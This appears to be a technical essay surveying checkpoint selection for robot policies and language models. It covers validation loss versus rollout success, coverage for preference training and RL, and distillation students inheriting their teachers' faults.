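The p-values imply that the comparison covered about 19 agents, so these figures are imprecise. The plausible range is roughly 0 to 0.75 for log-probability and, if the same agents took both tests, 0.55 to 0.9 for the suite. The agents also differed in size, design and training data, and some couldn't see, which makes them easier to rank than neighboring checkpoints from one run. Log-probability was mainly useful for spotting poor agents, because many of the good ones had nearly the same score.

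The suite still needs human judges and a simulator that can restore a scene exactly, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. The setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite can't test conversations or object handovers. The team later used it to evaluate more than 500 agents, but a correlation measured on about 19 agents is weaker evidence about the best of 500, especially when developers have used the same test to guide their changes.

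The scripted tasks show how such a relationship can fail to hold. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the DeepMind team used RL to train some agents to succeed at those tasks. These agents did well on the tasks but struggled when interacting with people. Agents trained on human judgments of progress improved both on the scripted tasks and in interactions with people.

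### An arm that never starts

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) is the most detailed comparison on a physical robot, testing 82 checkpoints in 930 rollouts. A low-cost arm, the SO-101, had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and kept 25 others for validation. ACT predicts a series of actions directly, while Diffusion Policy starts with random noise and refines it into actions. The other two, SmolVLA and π0.5, are pretrained models. Cowling also trained Diffusion Policy on a copy of the data without the pause before the demonstrator first moves, for a total of five model lines.

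The four kinds of policy have different training losses, so Cowling compared them by the average error in their predicted actions:

$$\text{action error}=\frac{1}{6NH}\sum_{\text{frames, steps, joints}}\left|\hat a-a\right|$$

Here $\hat a$ is the predicted action and $a$ is the demonstrator's. The average covers $N$ video frames, the arm's six joints, and the $H$ steps the robot carries out before it plans again.

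Within each model line, lower error went with more success. This correlation is not clear support for the metric, because more demonstrations both lowered the error and raised success. To see how much of the correlation this explained, Cowling simulated results in which success depended only on the number of demonstrations. He also compared models trained on the same demonstrations with different seeds. In the table, a correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with more success.

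| Model line | Error and success | Expected from the amount of data alone | Among models trained on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, pause kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

None of the correlations in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The metric therefore gave Cowling little information beyond the number of demonstrations he had used, which he already knew.

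The results for ACT's seeds differed no more than chance would produce, so there may have been no real differences to predict. Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance. With 200 demonstrations, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten rollouts for the four seeds, yet their action errors were within about 1 percent of each other.

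With 200 demonstrations, action error and success had a correlation of +0.90 across the five model lines, so the lines closest to the demonstrator tended to succeed least often. Diffusion Policy trained with the pause had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated rankings of five items would correlate this strongly, in one direction or the other, about one time in twelve. Cowling also measured the errors over different lengths of time: 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Predictions get worse further into the future, so only the error levels of SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of rollouts and π0.5 in 73 percent.

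Almost all of that difference came from rollouts in which the arm never moved. When it did move, the two models succeeded 71 and 73 percent of the time. The arm never moved in 47 percent of SmolVLA's rollouts overall and in 96 percent of those by Diffusion Policy trained with the pause. This never happened with ACT or π0.5.

Successful demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The closest they come is the pause at the beginning, when the right action is to hold still. A policy that tends to stay still scores well on those frames. In the recording, the demonstrator soon moves the arm, and the policy then only has to continue a motion that someone else began. In a rollout, staying still leaves the camera image almost unchanged, so the policy is likely to stay still again. Cowling compares this to driving policies that stop and fail to set off again,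 which researchers call the *inertia problem*.

Removing the pause from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 in matched comparisons. Its validation scores got slightly worse, but they aren't strictly comparable because the validation recordings had lost their pauses too. Lighting also mattered, since the room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings. When Diffusion Policy was trained with the pause, the arm started in 2 of 50 rollouts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. Recordings made under the training conditions couldn't have revealed this sensitivity to lighting either.

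The metric was more informative once the arm was moving. Among SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm started, action error had a correlation of −0.81 with success, while its correlation with how often the arm started was −0.18. Cowling therefore recommends reporting how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds after starting.

The loss used in training was misleading in another way. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, validation loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint and then rose to two to five times that level, while action error stayed about level or fell by as much as 29 percent. These models learn by removing noise from demonstrated actions, and the loss averages their performance over every noise level. A model that has memorized its demonstrations pulls noisy inputs toward the demonstrated actions. This raises the loss on unfamiliar actions, but the full denoising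 process can still produce a suitable movement. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended these runs a tenth of the way through.

Cowling suggests using action error to decide when to stop training, but the study doesn't test this, because it ran only the final checkpoints on the robot. The results also come from one task and one robot arm in one laboratory, so they show that the ranking can fail badly but not how often it does.

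### Counting only the errors that matter

Some researchers have tried to improve action error as a metric rather than abandon it. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper moving a bottle. The grasp has to be precise, but the gripper can carry the bottle along many paths. The carrying takes longer and varies more, so it accounts for most of the average error. The method uses an AI model to mark the parts of each demonstration where precision matters, such as grasping or inserting an object. It then measures squared error only in those parts, after smoothing the predictions as the robot would and allowing for small differences in timing.

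Across 27 simulated policies, the repaired metric strengthened the correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87. The policy with the lowest ordinary error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, which the repaired metric picked. Most of the improvement in correlation came from measuring error only on the marked stretches. The team's smoothing and timing settings were the ones that worked best on these same 27 policies, so the gain from those settings may be slightly exaggerated.

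The repaired metric's benefit depended on how the policies differed. Both metrics perfectly ranked five checkpoints from different points in training. Among models trained on different amounts of data, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, meaning that models with higher error tended to succeed more often, while the repaired metric had the expected negative correlation, at −0.70. In Cowling's study, ordinary error correctly ranked models trained on different amounts of data, so a developer can't assume that a metric that worked in one setup will work in another.

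The repair also failed in some of the tests on a physical robot. Different people had collected the training and validation demonstrations for folding a towel and unplugging a cable. On the unplugging task in new surroundings, both metrics tended to favor the worse policies. A policy can get a high error simply because it has learned one operator's style and the validation set contains another's.

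*RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) addresses two faults of average error as a metric. Average error penalizes harmless deviations, and it gives full weight to predictions made after a serious mistake, even though the robot would probably no longer be in the recorded state.

RACE estimates how much deviation is harmless from a set of successful recordings. For each recorded state, the software finds the most similar states in the set and measures how much the actions taken there differ. It uses these differences to set a threshold, which is loose where successful actions vary, as in moving through open space, and tight where they agree, as in placing an object. If a predicted action deviates from the recorded one by $\delta_t$ and the threshold is $\eta_t$, the basic score for that step is

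$$w_t=\exp\left(-\max\left(\frac{\delta_t}{\eta_t}-1,\;0\right)\right)$$

Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, so copying the demonstrator more closely earns nothing extra. The software calculates this separately for different kinds of movement, such as translation and rotation, and combines the results into a step score, $p_t$, that gives more influence to the worst. It then multiplies the step scores together as the recording proceeds and averages the running product:

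$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u$$

Suppose a policy stays within the threshold on 99 of 100 steps and deviates by three times the threshold on the other. With only one kind of movement, that step scores 0.135. The total score is 0.30 if the mistake comes at step 20 and 0.90 if it comes at step 90. A plain average of the step scores would be 0.99 in both cases.

The running product makes the choice of threshold important. A policy that exceeds the threshold by 5 percent at every step would score 0.19, less than the policy with one serious early mistake.

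Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks for two robot arms. They trained ten policies per task, saved 12 checkpoints from each and measured every checkpoint's success in 200 rollouts. RACE ranked the checkpoints using ten held-out demonstrations per task. Its average rank correlation with success, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for validation loss. The 95 percent intervals overlap, ranging from 0.72 to 0.92 for RACE and from 0.01 to 0.93 for validation loss.

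The results for individual tasks explain the wide interval. On six of the eight, both did well. Validation loss had the higher average correlation on those six, 0.91 against 0.87, but only because RACE did much worse on one of them, Drawer Cleanup. On the other two tasks, validation loss tended to rank the better checkpoints lower:

| Task | RACE | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other six tasks | 0.87 | 0.91 |
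| Coffee | 0.59 | −0.40 |
| Can Sort | 0.82 | −0.89 |

On Can Sort, choosing by validation loss lost 98 percent of the difference in success between the best and worst checkpoints, while choosing by RACE lost 4 percent. RACE's main advantage in these tests was therefore that it avoided very bad choices. This matters because a developer who hasn't run any rollouts can't tell which tasks will reverse the ranking.

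RACE also ranked checkpoints better than validation loss did in tests on a physical arm. Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 rollouts with two kinds of policy on three tasks each. For a diffusion policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse order of their success, while RACE's ranking agreed with success. For a version of π0.5, validation loss was moderately useful, but RACE was better.

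Another experiment tested whether the location of an error matters more than its size. The team added small amounts of noise to all of a policy's actions, or larger amounts only at critical moments, such as when the robot was lining up the lid of a box. Both changes had the same effect on average error. Noise in all actions lowered success by 4 percentage points and RACE's score by 1 percent. Noise at the critical moments lowered success by 40 percentage points and RACE's score by 53 percent.

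### What a repaired metric still needs

Both repairs work by adding information about which differences affect the outcome. Huang and colleagues get it from an AI model's judgment of the video, and Kim and colleagues get it from the variation among successful recordings. On four of the simulated tasks, using the same threshold in every state reduced RACE's correlation from 0.76 to 0.42, while replacing the running product with a plain average reduced it only to 0.63. So knowing which deviations are harmless seems to matter more than giving less weight to what follows a mistake.

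Using the extra information involves settings that need tuning, and the 0.83 figure appears to come from tuning them separately for each task. When Kim and colleagues used the same settings for every task, the average correlation across three kinds of validation recording fell from 0.80 to 0.69. A developer who needs rollouts to tune the settings has to run some of the rollouts that the metric is meant to replace.

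Neither repair adds situations that the recordings lack, and neither paper tests a policy that never starts. RACE might detect such a policy, because a wrong action early in a recording lowers the rest of the score. But if demonstrators pause for different lengths of time, the recordings will show both stillness and movement from similar resting states, and the threshold may be loose enough to accept a policy that stays still. Cowling proposes a separate check, which he has not yet tried, that would show a policy the opening frames and measure whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

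Even where RACE worked well, its first choice was the best checkpoint only 44 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for validation loss. RACE's top five included the best checkpoint 95 percent of the time, versus 75 percent for validation loss, so RACE is better suited to shortlisting checkpoints for rollouts than to making the final choice.

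## What the kept checkpoint lets raters see and reward

Rollouts can show which of two finished robot policies is better, but a language model entering the human feedback stage still has training ahead, so the checkpoint with the best answers now may not lead to the best model. The outcome depends heavily on the checkpoint's *coverage*, the range of behaviors likely enough to appear when developers sample it. Two checkpoints whose answers are equally good on average can differ in coverage, which affects what raters see, what the reward model learns and how much later training can change the model.

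Suppose a developer wants a model to ask what the user means when a request is ambiguous. Checkpoint A does this in 2 percent of its answers to such requests, and checkpoint B in 0.1 percent.

### Which answers reach the raters

Raters usually compare two of the SFT model's answers to each prompt, as *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes, though some developers collect more. If a checkpoint shows a behavior with probability $p$ and writes $k$ answers, the chance that raters see the behavior at least once is

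$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With four answers per prompt, the chance that at least one asks a clarifying question is 7.76 percent for A and 0.40 percent for B. Over 10,000 ambiguous prompts, raters would see a clarifying question on about 776 prompts with A and 40 with B. To reach 776 with B, the developer would need about 194,000 prompts with four answers each, or 81 answers to each of the original 10,000.

The reward model is trained only on the resulting comparisons. Suppose each of these prompts supplies one comparison between an answer with a clarifying question and one without, and raters prefer the question 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of one point. The 776 comparisons from A would determine that advantage to within about 0.16 points. The 40 from B would leave a margin of 0.7 points, so a reward model trained on them could assign the question an advantage of anywhere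 from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

B's data would not show the problem. Raters would still pick winners on the other 9,960 prompts, and the reward model would learn to tell those answers apart. A set of four answers always has a best one, so no failure would be recorded, as it would be for a math problem that no attempt solves.

A wider range of behavior gives raters more faults to correct as well as more good behavior to reward. If A also praises weak work 2 percent of the time and B does so 0.1 percent of the time, raters get about 20 times as many chances to reject that praise in A.

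### How far preference training can move a behavior

Once the reward model is ready, the usual objective maximizes its score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a fixed reward, the best possible solution has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one. The proof takes one step. For any model $\pi$, the objective can be rewritten as

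$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right]$$

Training can't change the first term, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

If a behavior has probability $p$ in the reference model and a reward advantage of $\Delta$ over every other answer, its probability at the optimum is

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

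An advantage of $3\beta$ multiplies the odds of the behavior by $e^3$, or about 20. For the two checkpoints this gives

$$\text{A: }\frac{0.02\times20.1}{0.98+0.02\times20.1}=0.29\qquad\text{B: }\frac{0.001\times20.1}{0.999+0.001\times20.1}=0.02$$

A model trained from A asks a clarifying question 29 percent of the time, while one trained from B asks 2 percent of the time, which was A's rate before training. For training from B to reach 29 percent, asking would need a reward advantage of about $6\beta$. A behavior with zero probability in the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

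Halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the reward advantage, so it would also bring B to 29 percent. But it would loosen the restraint on everything else too, including answers that the reward model overrates. If a fault started at 0.1 percent and the reward model mistakenly gave it the same advantage as B, it would also rise to 29 percent.

The same formula applies to faults. A fault that A shows 2 percent of the time falls to 0.1 percent if its reward is $3\beta$ lower than that of other answers, and raters will have seen plenty of examples of it. This is an argument for preferring A even if its average answer is slightly worse, because feedback can suppress a fault that raters notice but can't do much for a good habit that they never see. The argument fails for faults that raters don't recognize or that they like, such as flattery.

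Errors in the reward model make the outcome of training from B less predictable as well as worse. If $\beta$ is a third of a point, the true one-point advantage equals $3\beta$. With the margins of error included, the formula gives a range of 20 to 40 percent for how often a model trained from A would ask a question, and 0.2 to 14 percent for one trained from B.

The optimum is a poor forecast of the result of training when $\beta$ is very small. At $\beta=0.05$, a one-point advantage is $20\beta$, and the formula gives the behavior almost all the probability under either checkpoint. But RL can only reinforce answers that the model produces. With 16 answers per prompt, as in Nemotron 3 Nano's feedback stage, at least one clarifying question would appear on 28 percent of prompts with A and 1.6 percent with B.

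In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used RL to teach models an exact movie quote, rewarding only the complete quote. Qwen2-7B initially produced the quote about 3.5 percent of the time, and it made no progress for 40 steps before learning it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5 percent and never learned it. The two models differ in size and training, so the threshold these results suggest is only a rough guide. In a cleaner test, the team changed the starting probability by fine-tuning. RL quickly taught the quote to models whose fine-tuning had made it more likely, but failed completely with models whose fine-tuning had suppressed it.

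A reward for partial success can overcome this limit. When Clay and colleagues scored outputs by the number of edits needed to turn them into the quote, RL could teach the quote even to models that almost never produced it. A reward model trained on human comparisons also gives every answer a score, so it might move B gradually toward asking clarifying questions. But it would have to give higher scores to answers that are closer to a clarifying question, and B's raters supplied evidence from only 40 prompts.

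### When the lowest-loss checkpoint makes a poor reference

DPO trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer, $y^+$, and a rejected one, $y^-$. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that the reference model sets how much each pair counts. The weight on a pair is

$$\lambda=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

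where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training normally starts from the reference model itself, so the two terms cancel and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the new model shifts toward the preferred answer, the weight falls.

This can leave a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, and $\beta$ is 1. Once training has increased the preferred answer's relative likelihood 20-fold, the weight is below 0.05. The model has almost stopped learning from the pair, yet the rejected answer is still five times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.43, so training could go on to reverse the order. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), both reference models and the models trained from them rank many pairs wrongly on most preference datasets.

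A low validation loss doesn't show that a checkpoint ranks such pairs well. The loss covers only the reference answer, so a checkpoint could give a slightly worse version just as much probability without penalty. In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT checkpoints as the starting point and reference model for preference training. The choice of checkpoint substantially affected the final model, and the one with the lowest validation loss was often a poor choice. They attribute this to a conflict between SFT, which teaches a model to imitate answers, and preference training, which requires it to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

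Their alternative, RewardRank, estimates how well a checkpoint already matches the preferences it is about to learn, without training it further. On Zephyr, a public recipe for SFT followed by DPO, the checkpoint chosen this way raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6 percent compared with baselines. This is a relative gain, so a rise from 10 to 16.8 percent would be about the same improvement.

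The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, so it reflects an AI judge's preferences. Zephyr's preference pairs are a fixed set of other models' answers, which an AI judge graded in advance. The choice of checkpoint therefore couldn't change which answers that judge saw, and Li and colleagues measured only how the choice affected training. If the kept checkpoint also wrote the answers for raters, a bad choice could do further damage.

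In *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. When the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO training, and the resulting model generalizes less well.

The starting point and the reference can be different checkpoints. Pan and colleagues first trained an SFT model on preferences in the usual way. They then started again from the SFT model and trained it on the same pairs, using the model from the first round as the reference. This added an average of 2.5 points to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, another test with an AI judge. A developer who has kept a poor reference can therefore undo some of the harm by replacing it.

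The weights that preference training starts from also affect its results. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports that lowering the learning rate in SFT improved the results of later preference training, even with the same settings for that later training. With SimPO, the gain was about 5 points for Llama3-8B and 6 for a Mistral model. SimPO has no reference model to anchor training, so the improvement must have come from the starting weights.

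*From SFT to RL* (2026) found that longer SFT helped, although these results might suggest stopping it early. The study trained models to detect vulnerabilities in code, and DPO from a checkpoint with five epochs of SFT scored 34.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than DPO from one with a single epoch. The gain was 14.5 percent with ORPO, a similar method. Here too the preference pairs were fixed in advance, so a loss of variety in the checkpoint's own answers would have done less harm than in RL.

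### Rare behaviors lost before preference training

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) tested what happens when a model loses behaviors before preference training begins. Developers often distill a large model into a small one and then train the small one on preferences, which takes less compute. Cha and Cho compared this with the reverse order, training the large model on preferences and then distilling it.

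Their first experiment used points on a plane instead of text. The real data formed eight clusters. The larger model reproduced six of them, and the distilled model kept only three or four, losing the rarer ones. The reward was highest near one cluster. Before any preference training, the larger model produced more than twice as many points in the highest-reward region as the distilled model that kept three clusters.

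Preference training widened this gap. Over 20 random seeds, the models that learned preferences before distillation ended with higher rewards and varied less from seed to seed. This held for two kinds of RL and for DPO. When distillation came first, the model's reward soon leveled off despite more training. Some settings made it cover more of the original data by spreading its output widely, but it didn't recover the missing cluster.

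Cha and Cho attribute the failure to the two effects described above. The distilled model rarely samples the target, and the reference model hinders any move toward it. But they slightly overstate the problem for DPO when they say the gradient vanishes for pairs whose preferred answer is very rare in the reference model. Such a pair starts training with a weight of 0.5, like every other pair. The weight shrinks only once the model has moved, so the obstacle is real but arises later than they suggest.

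The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho trained a 360-million-parameter model on text from a 1.7-billion-parameter one, then distilled it into a smaller model. They did preference training either before or after distillation, and the final model had 135 million parameters in both cases. With RL, doing preference training first led to higher reward, a closer match to the target and wider coverage of the original text. With DPO, it also improved reward and the match to the target but slightly reduced coverage.

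The language experiment is weaker evidence about rare behaviors than the cluster experiment. Its reward was the probability that another small model assigned to each sentence, and Cha and Cho had trained that model on low-temperature samples. Low temperatures favor common text, so the target was a narrower version of what the models already wrote most often. The two orders of preference training and distillation also applied preference training to models of different sizes, and the larger one may simply have learned better. The results support doing preference training before distillation, at least at this small scale. They don't show how much coverage differs between neighboring checkpoints from one SFT run, which are the same size and trained on the same data.

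### When low loss protects coverage

If the reference answers contain a behavior, validation loss penalizes a checkpoint for dropping it. Suppose the teacher asks a clarifying question 2 percent of the time, as A does. B's extra loss per answer is then

$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.001}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.999}=0.041\text{ nats}$$

A therefore has the lower loss, but over a 200-token answer the difference is only 0.0002 nats per token. B could offset this by predicting punctuation slightly better. If someone had removed all the clarifying questions from the reference answers, B would have the lower loss.

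Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that concentrates on this kind of neglect:

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\geq N\right]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that produced the reference answers and $p_\theta$ is the candidate model. The measure is the share of answers from $q$ that $p_\theta$ is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than $q$ is, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when a model makes about $N$ attempts and keeps the best.

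In the example, B produces clarifying questions 20 times too rarely, so its value at $N=20$ is 2 percent and A's is zero. At $N=50$ both are zero, because 50 attempts are enough to make up for a twentyfold shortage.

KL divergence is the average of the log of the same ratio, so it limits how bad coverage can be. For $N$ of at least $e$,

$$\text{Cov}_N\leq\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}{\ln N-1}$$

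For B at $N=20$, the limit is $0.041/2.0$, about 2.1 percent, which is barely above the true value. The limit is much less useful for long answers because the KL divergence of a whole answer usually grows with its length. In a graph pathfinding test, Chen and colleagues found that longer answers raised the divergence without making coverage worse.

The same test shows why training on loss can work better than selecting checkpoints by it. Chen and colleagues prove that training a model to predict reference text tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss. But late in their runs, coverage sometimes got worse while KL divergence kept falling. Checkpoints chosen through a tournament designed to protect coverage succeeded more often over many attempts than those with the lowest KL divergence. With few attempts, coverage and KL divergence predicted success about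 equally well.

Developers usually can't calculate this measure, because they have the reference answers but not their probabilities. In distillation, though, a developer who can run the teacher can sample its answers, score each one under both models, and count those that are at least $N$ times less likely under the student than under the teacher.

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, offer more encouraging evidence about choosing by loss. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write five solutions to each programming problem, asking each time for one that differed from the earlier attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on all five as if it had written them independently. For each benchmark they kept the epoch with the lowest validation loss on held-out problems, and they checked that choice by measuring pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in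 100 attempts:

| Benchmark | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 95.7% | 96.3% | 95.5% | Epoch 2 |
| MBPP+ | 88.4% | 88.4% | 87.2% | Epoch 1 |

The lowest-loss epoch was the best or tied for best on both benchmarks, but the differences are small. On HumanEval+, the best and worst epochs differ by about one problem out of 164. On MBPP+, epochs 2 and 3 differ by four or five problems out of 378, and the 95 percent interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

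The training data had a far larger effect. Fine-tuning on the varied solutions raised pass@100 on HumanEval+ from 85.1 to 96.0 percent. In a control experiment, Fithian and colleagues used solutions the model had written independently and selected the epoch by the same rule. Coverage rose by 0.7 points on HumanEval+ and 1.8 on MBPP+, and fell by 3.4 on a third benchmark. Low loss seems to go with wide coverage when the answers are varied, but perhaps not when they are similar. The team judged all the code with automatic tests and didn't train any of the models with RL.

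### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models on math solutions, trained them with RL on problems with checkable answers, and compared measurements taken after SFT with final accuracy on seven math benchmarks. For Llama3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variance in accuracy after RL.

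Loss on held-out solutions and pass@64 both predicted the outcome better. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the result after RL. The first two columns cover candidates that share a source of data but differ in the number of examples and epochs. The other two cover candidates trained on different selections of data, such as the shortest or longest solutions.

| Basis of the prediction | Llama, same source | Mistral, same source | Llama, different selections | Mistral, different selections |
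|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues left the loss out of the last two columns because a candidate trained on short solutions would have an advantage on short validation text. Pass@64 doesn't depend on how closely the wording matches, so it worked in both settings.

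The language-model studies in which the best-judged checkpoint came well after the lowest loss need not contradict this, because they judged the answers immediately after SFT. Extra epochs can make a model more accurate on its first try while removing the alternatives that RL would have built on. When Kang and colleagues trained a Mistral model on the same data for more epochs, its accuracy after SFT rose through the fourth epoch, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving after the second. SFT made a Qwen3 model much more accurate, but after RL it was worse than it would have been without SFT.

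The lowest-loss checkpoint may not be the best one to keep, because a model that has barely started SFT may have a fairly low loss and still solve few problems. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding candidates that have both lower accuracy and higher loss than others, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Repeating data isn't always harmful either. In most of their experiments, two passes through half the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

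Several smaller studies agree that long SFT can make later RL less effective. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs and found that too many epochs could limit the gains from RL. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, RL reached higher rewards from early SFT checkpoints than from later ones. *SignalReasoner* suggests that its final SFT checkpoint may have done worse after RL because the model had settled too firmly on the formatting and answer patterns of its training data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that long SFT can help a model that developers will use as it is but may hurt one that will go on to RL.

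Good coverage at the start of RL may not last. RL draws each new batch of answers from the current model, so, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, progress depends on the coverage the model still has. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that coverage can rise or fall. After RL on math, a Qwen model solved 25 of 30 competition problems at least once in many attempts, up from 23, while a Gemma model fell from 20 to 18.

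### Choosing for the next stage

If a checkpoint will go straight to users, they will see one answer at a time, so the less likely answers it could have given matter little. The developer can keep the checkpoint whose answers people or tests rate highest, even if its loss has risen well above the minimum.

For RL on checkable tasks, the evidence favors starting from the checkpoint that solves the most problems when given many attempts at each. *TailSFT* (2026) recommends setting the number of attempts close to the number RL will use, so that the test measures how often training will find something to reward. Such tests can miss rare successes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* calculates that a problem with no correct answer in 1,024 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.29 percent. In the running example, 1,024 answers from B would contain no clarifying question about 36 percent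 of the time.

For DPO on a fixed set of pairs, it makes more sense to measure how well each checkpoint already ranks those pairs, as RewardRank is meant to do. A long SFT stage may be less of a problem here, at least on a narrow task like finding vulnerabilities.

When people will compare the checkpoint's own answers, the best choice by arithmetic is the checkpoint with the widest coverage among those that answer reasonably well, but this is an inference. Kang and colleagues and Fithian and colleagues used checkable answers, Cha and Cho used a formula, and Li and colleagues reported a score from an AI judge. None of them compared checkpoints chosen by two selection rules using the same human raters and the same preference training. InstructGPT's raters preferred checkpoints from after the lowest-loss point, but they were rating SFT models, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't report how the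 lowest-loss checkpoint would have compared after RL.

A developer who is unsure can put off part of the decision by collecting answers from both checkpoints. With two answers from A and two from B on each of the 10,000 prompts, raters would see a clarifying question on about 415 prompts, roughly ten times as many as from B alone. The reward model could then learn how much raters value clarifying questions, whichever checkpoint the developer trains further. If raters do value them, the developer can start from A, as long as it has been saved.

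## Teacher traits that a similarity score carries along

Much of what a model copies from its teacher is harder for raters to notice than a clarifying question, and all of it counts toward a similarity score. A student with zero KL divergence from its teacher gives every answer exactly as often as the teacher does. If the teacher refuses 3 percent of harmless medical questions, answers simple questions in three paragraphs and always gets a certain date wrong, the student will too.

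A student that corrects one of these faults gets a worse score. Suppose each question has one right and one wrong answer. On 95 percent of questions, the teacher is right nine times in ten. On the other 5 percent, it has learned a falsehood and is right only one time in ten. A correcting student is right nine times in ten on both groups. A copying student is right eight times in ten on the first group and, like the teacher, one time in ten on the second.

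| Model | Accuracy | KL divergence from the teacher (nats per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86.0% | 0 |
| Correcting student | 90.0% | 0.088 |
| Copying student | 76.5% | 0.035 |

The copying student looks more than twice as close to the teacher, although it is much less accurate. Top-1 agreement also favors the copying student, at 100 percent compared with 95 percent for the correcting student.

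If models always give their most probable answer, agreement also limits how far their accuracy can differ. A student that agrees with its teacher on 95 percent of questions must be within 5 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. When a student is much less accurate than its teacher, most changes that raise agreement will also raise accuracy. Once the student is nearly as accurate as its teacher, raising agreement further may mean picking up more of the teacher's mistakes.

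### Does closeness go with quality?

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same examples, one from a teacher's probabilities and one from the true labels. The students saw as little as 2 percent of the teacher's training data. The more distillation raised a student's agreement with the teacher, compared with its label-trained twin, the more it tended to improve performance. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, distillation added 25 points of accuracy with a tenth of the data but only 2 points with all of it.

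*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* had found that closer agreement did not necessarily go with better performance. Scarce data may explain much of the difference, because it leaves students far below their teachers, where closer agreement can improve performance most. Some of the newer correlation may also come from dataset size, which changed both agreement and accuracy, as the number of demonstrations did in Cowling's robot study. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about candidates that all learned from the same data.

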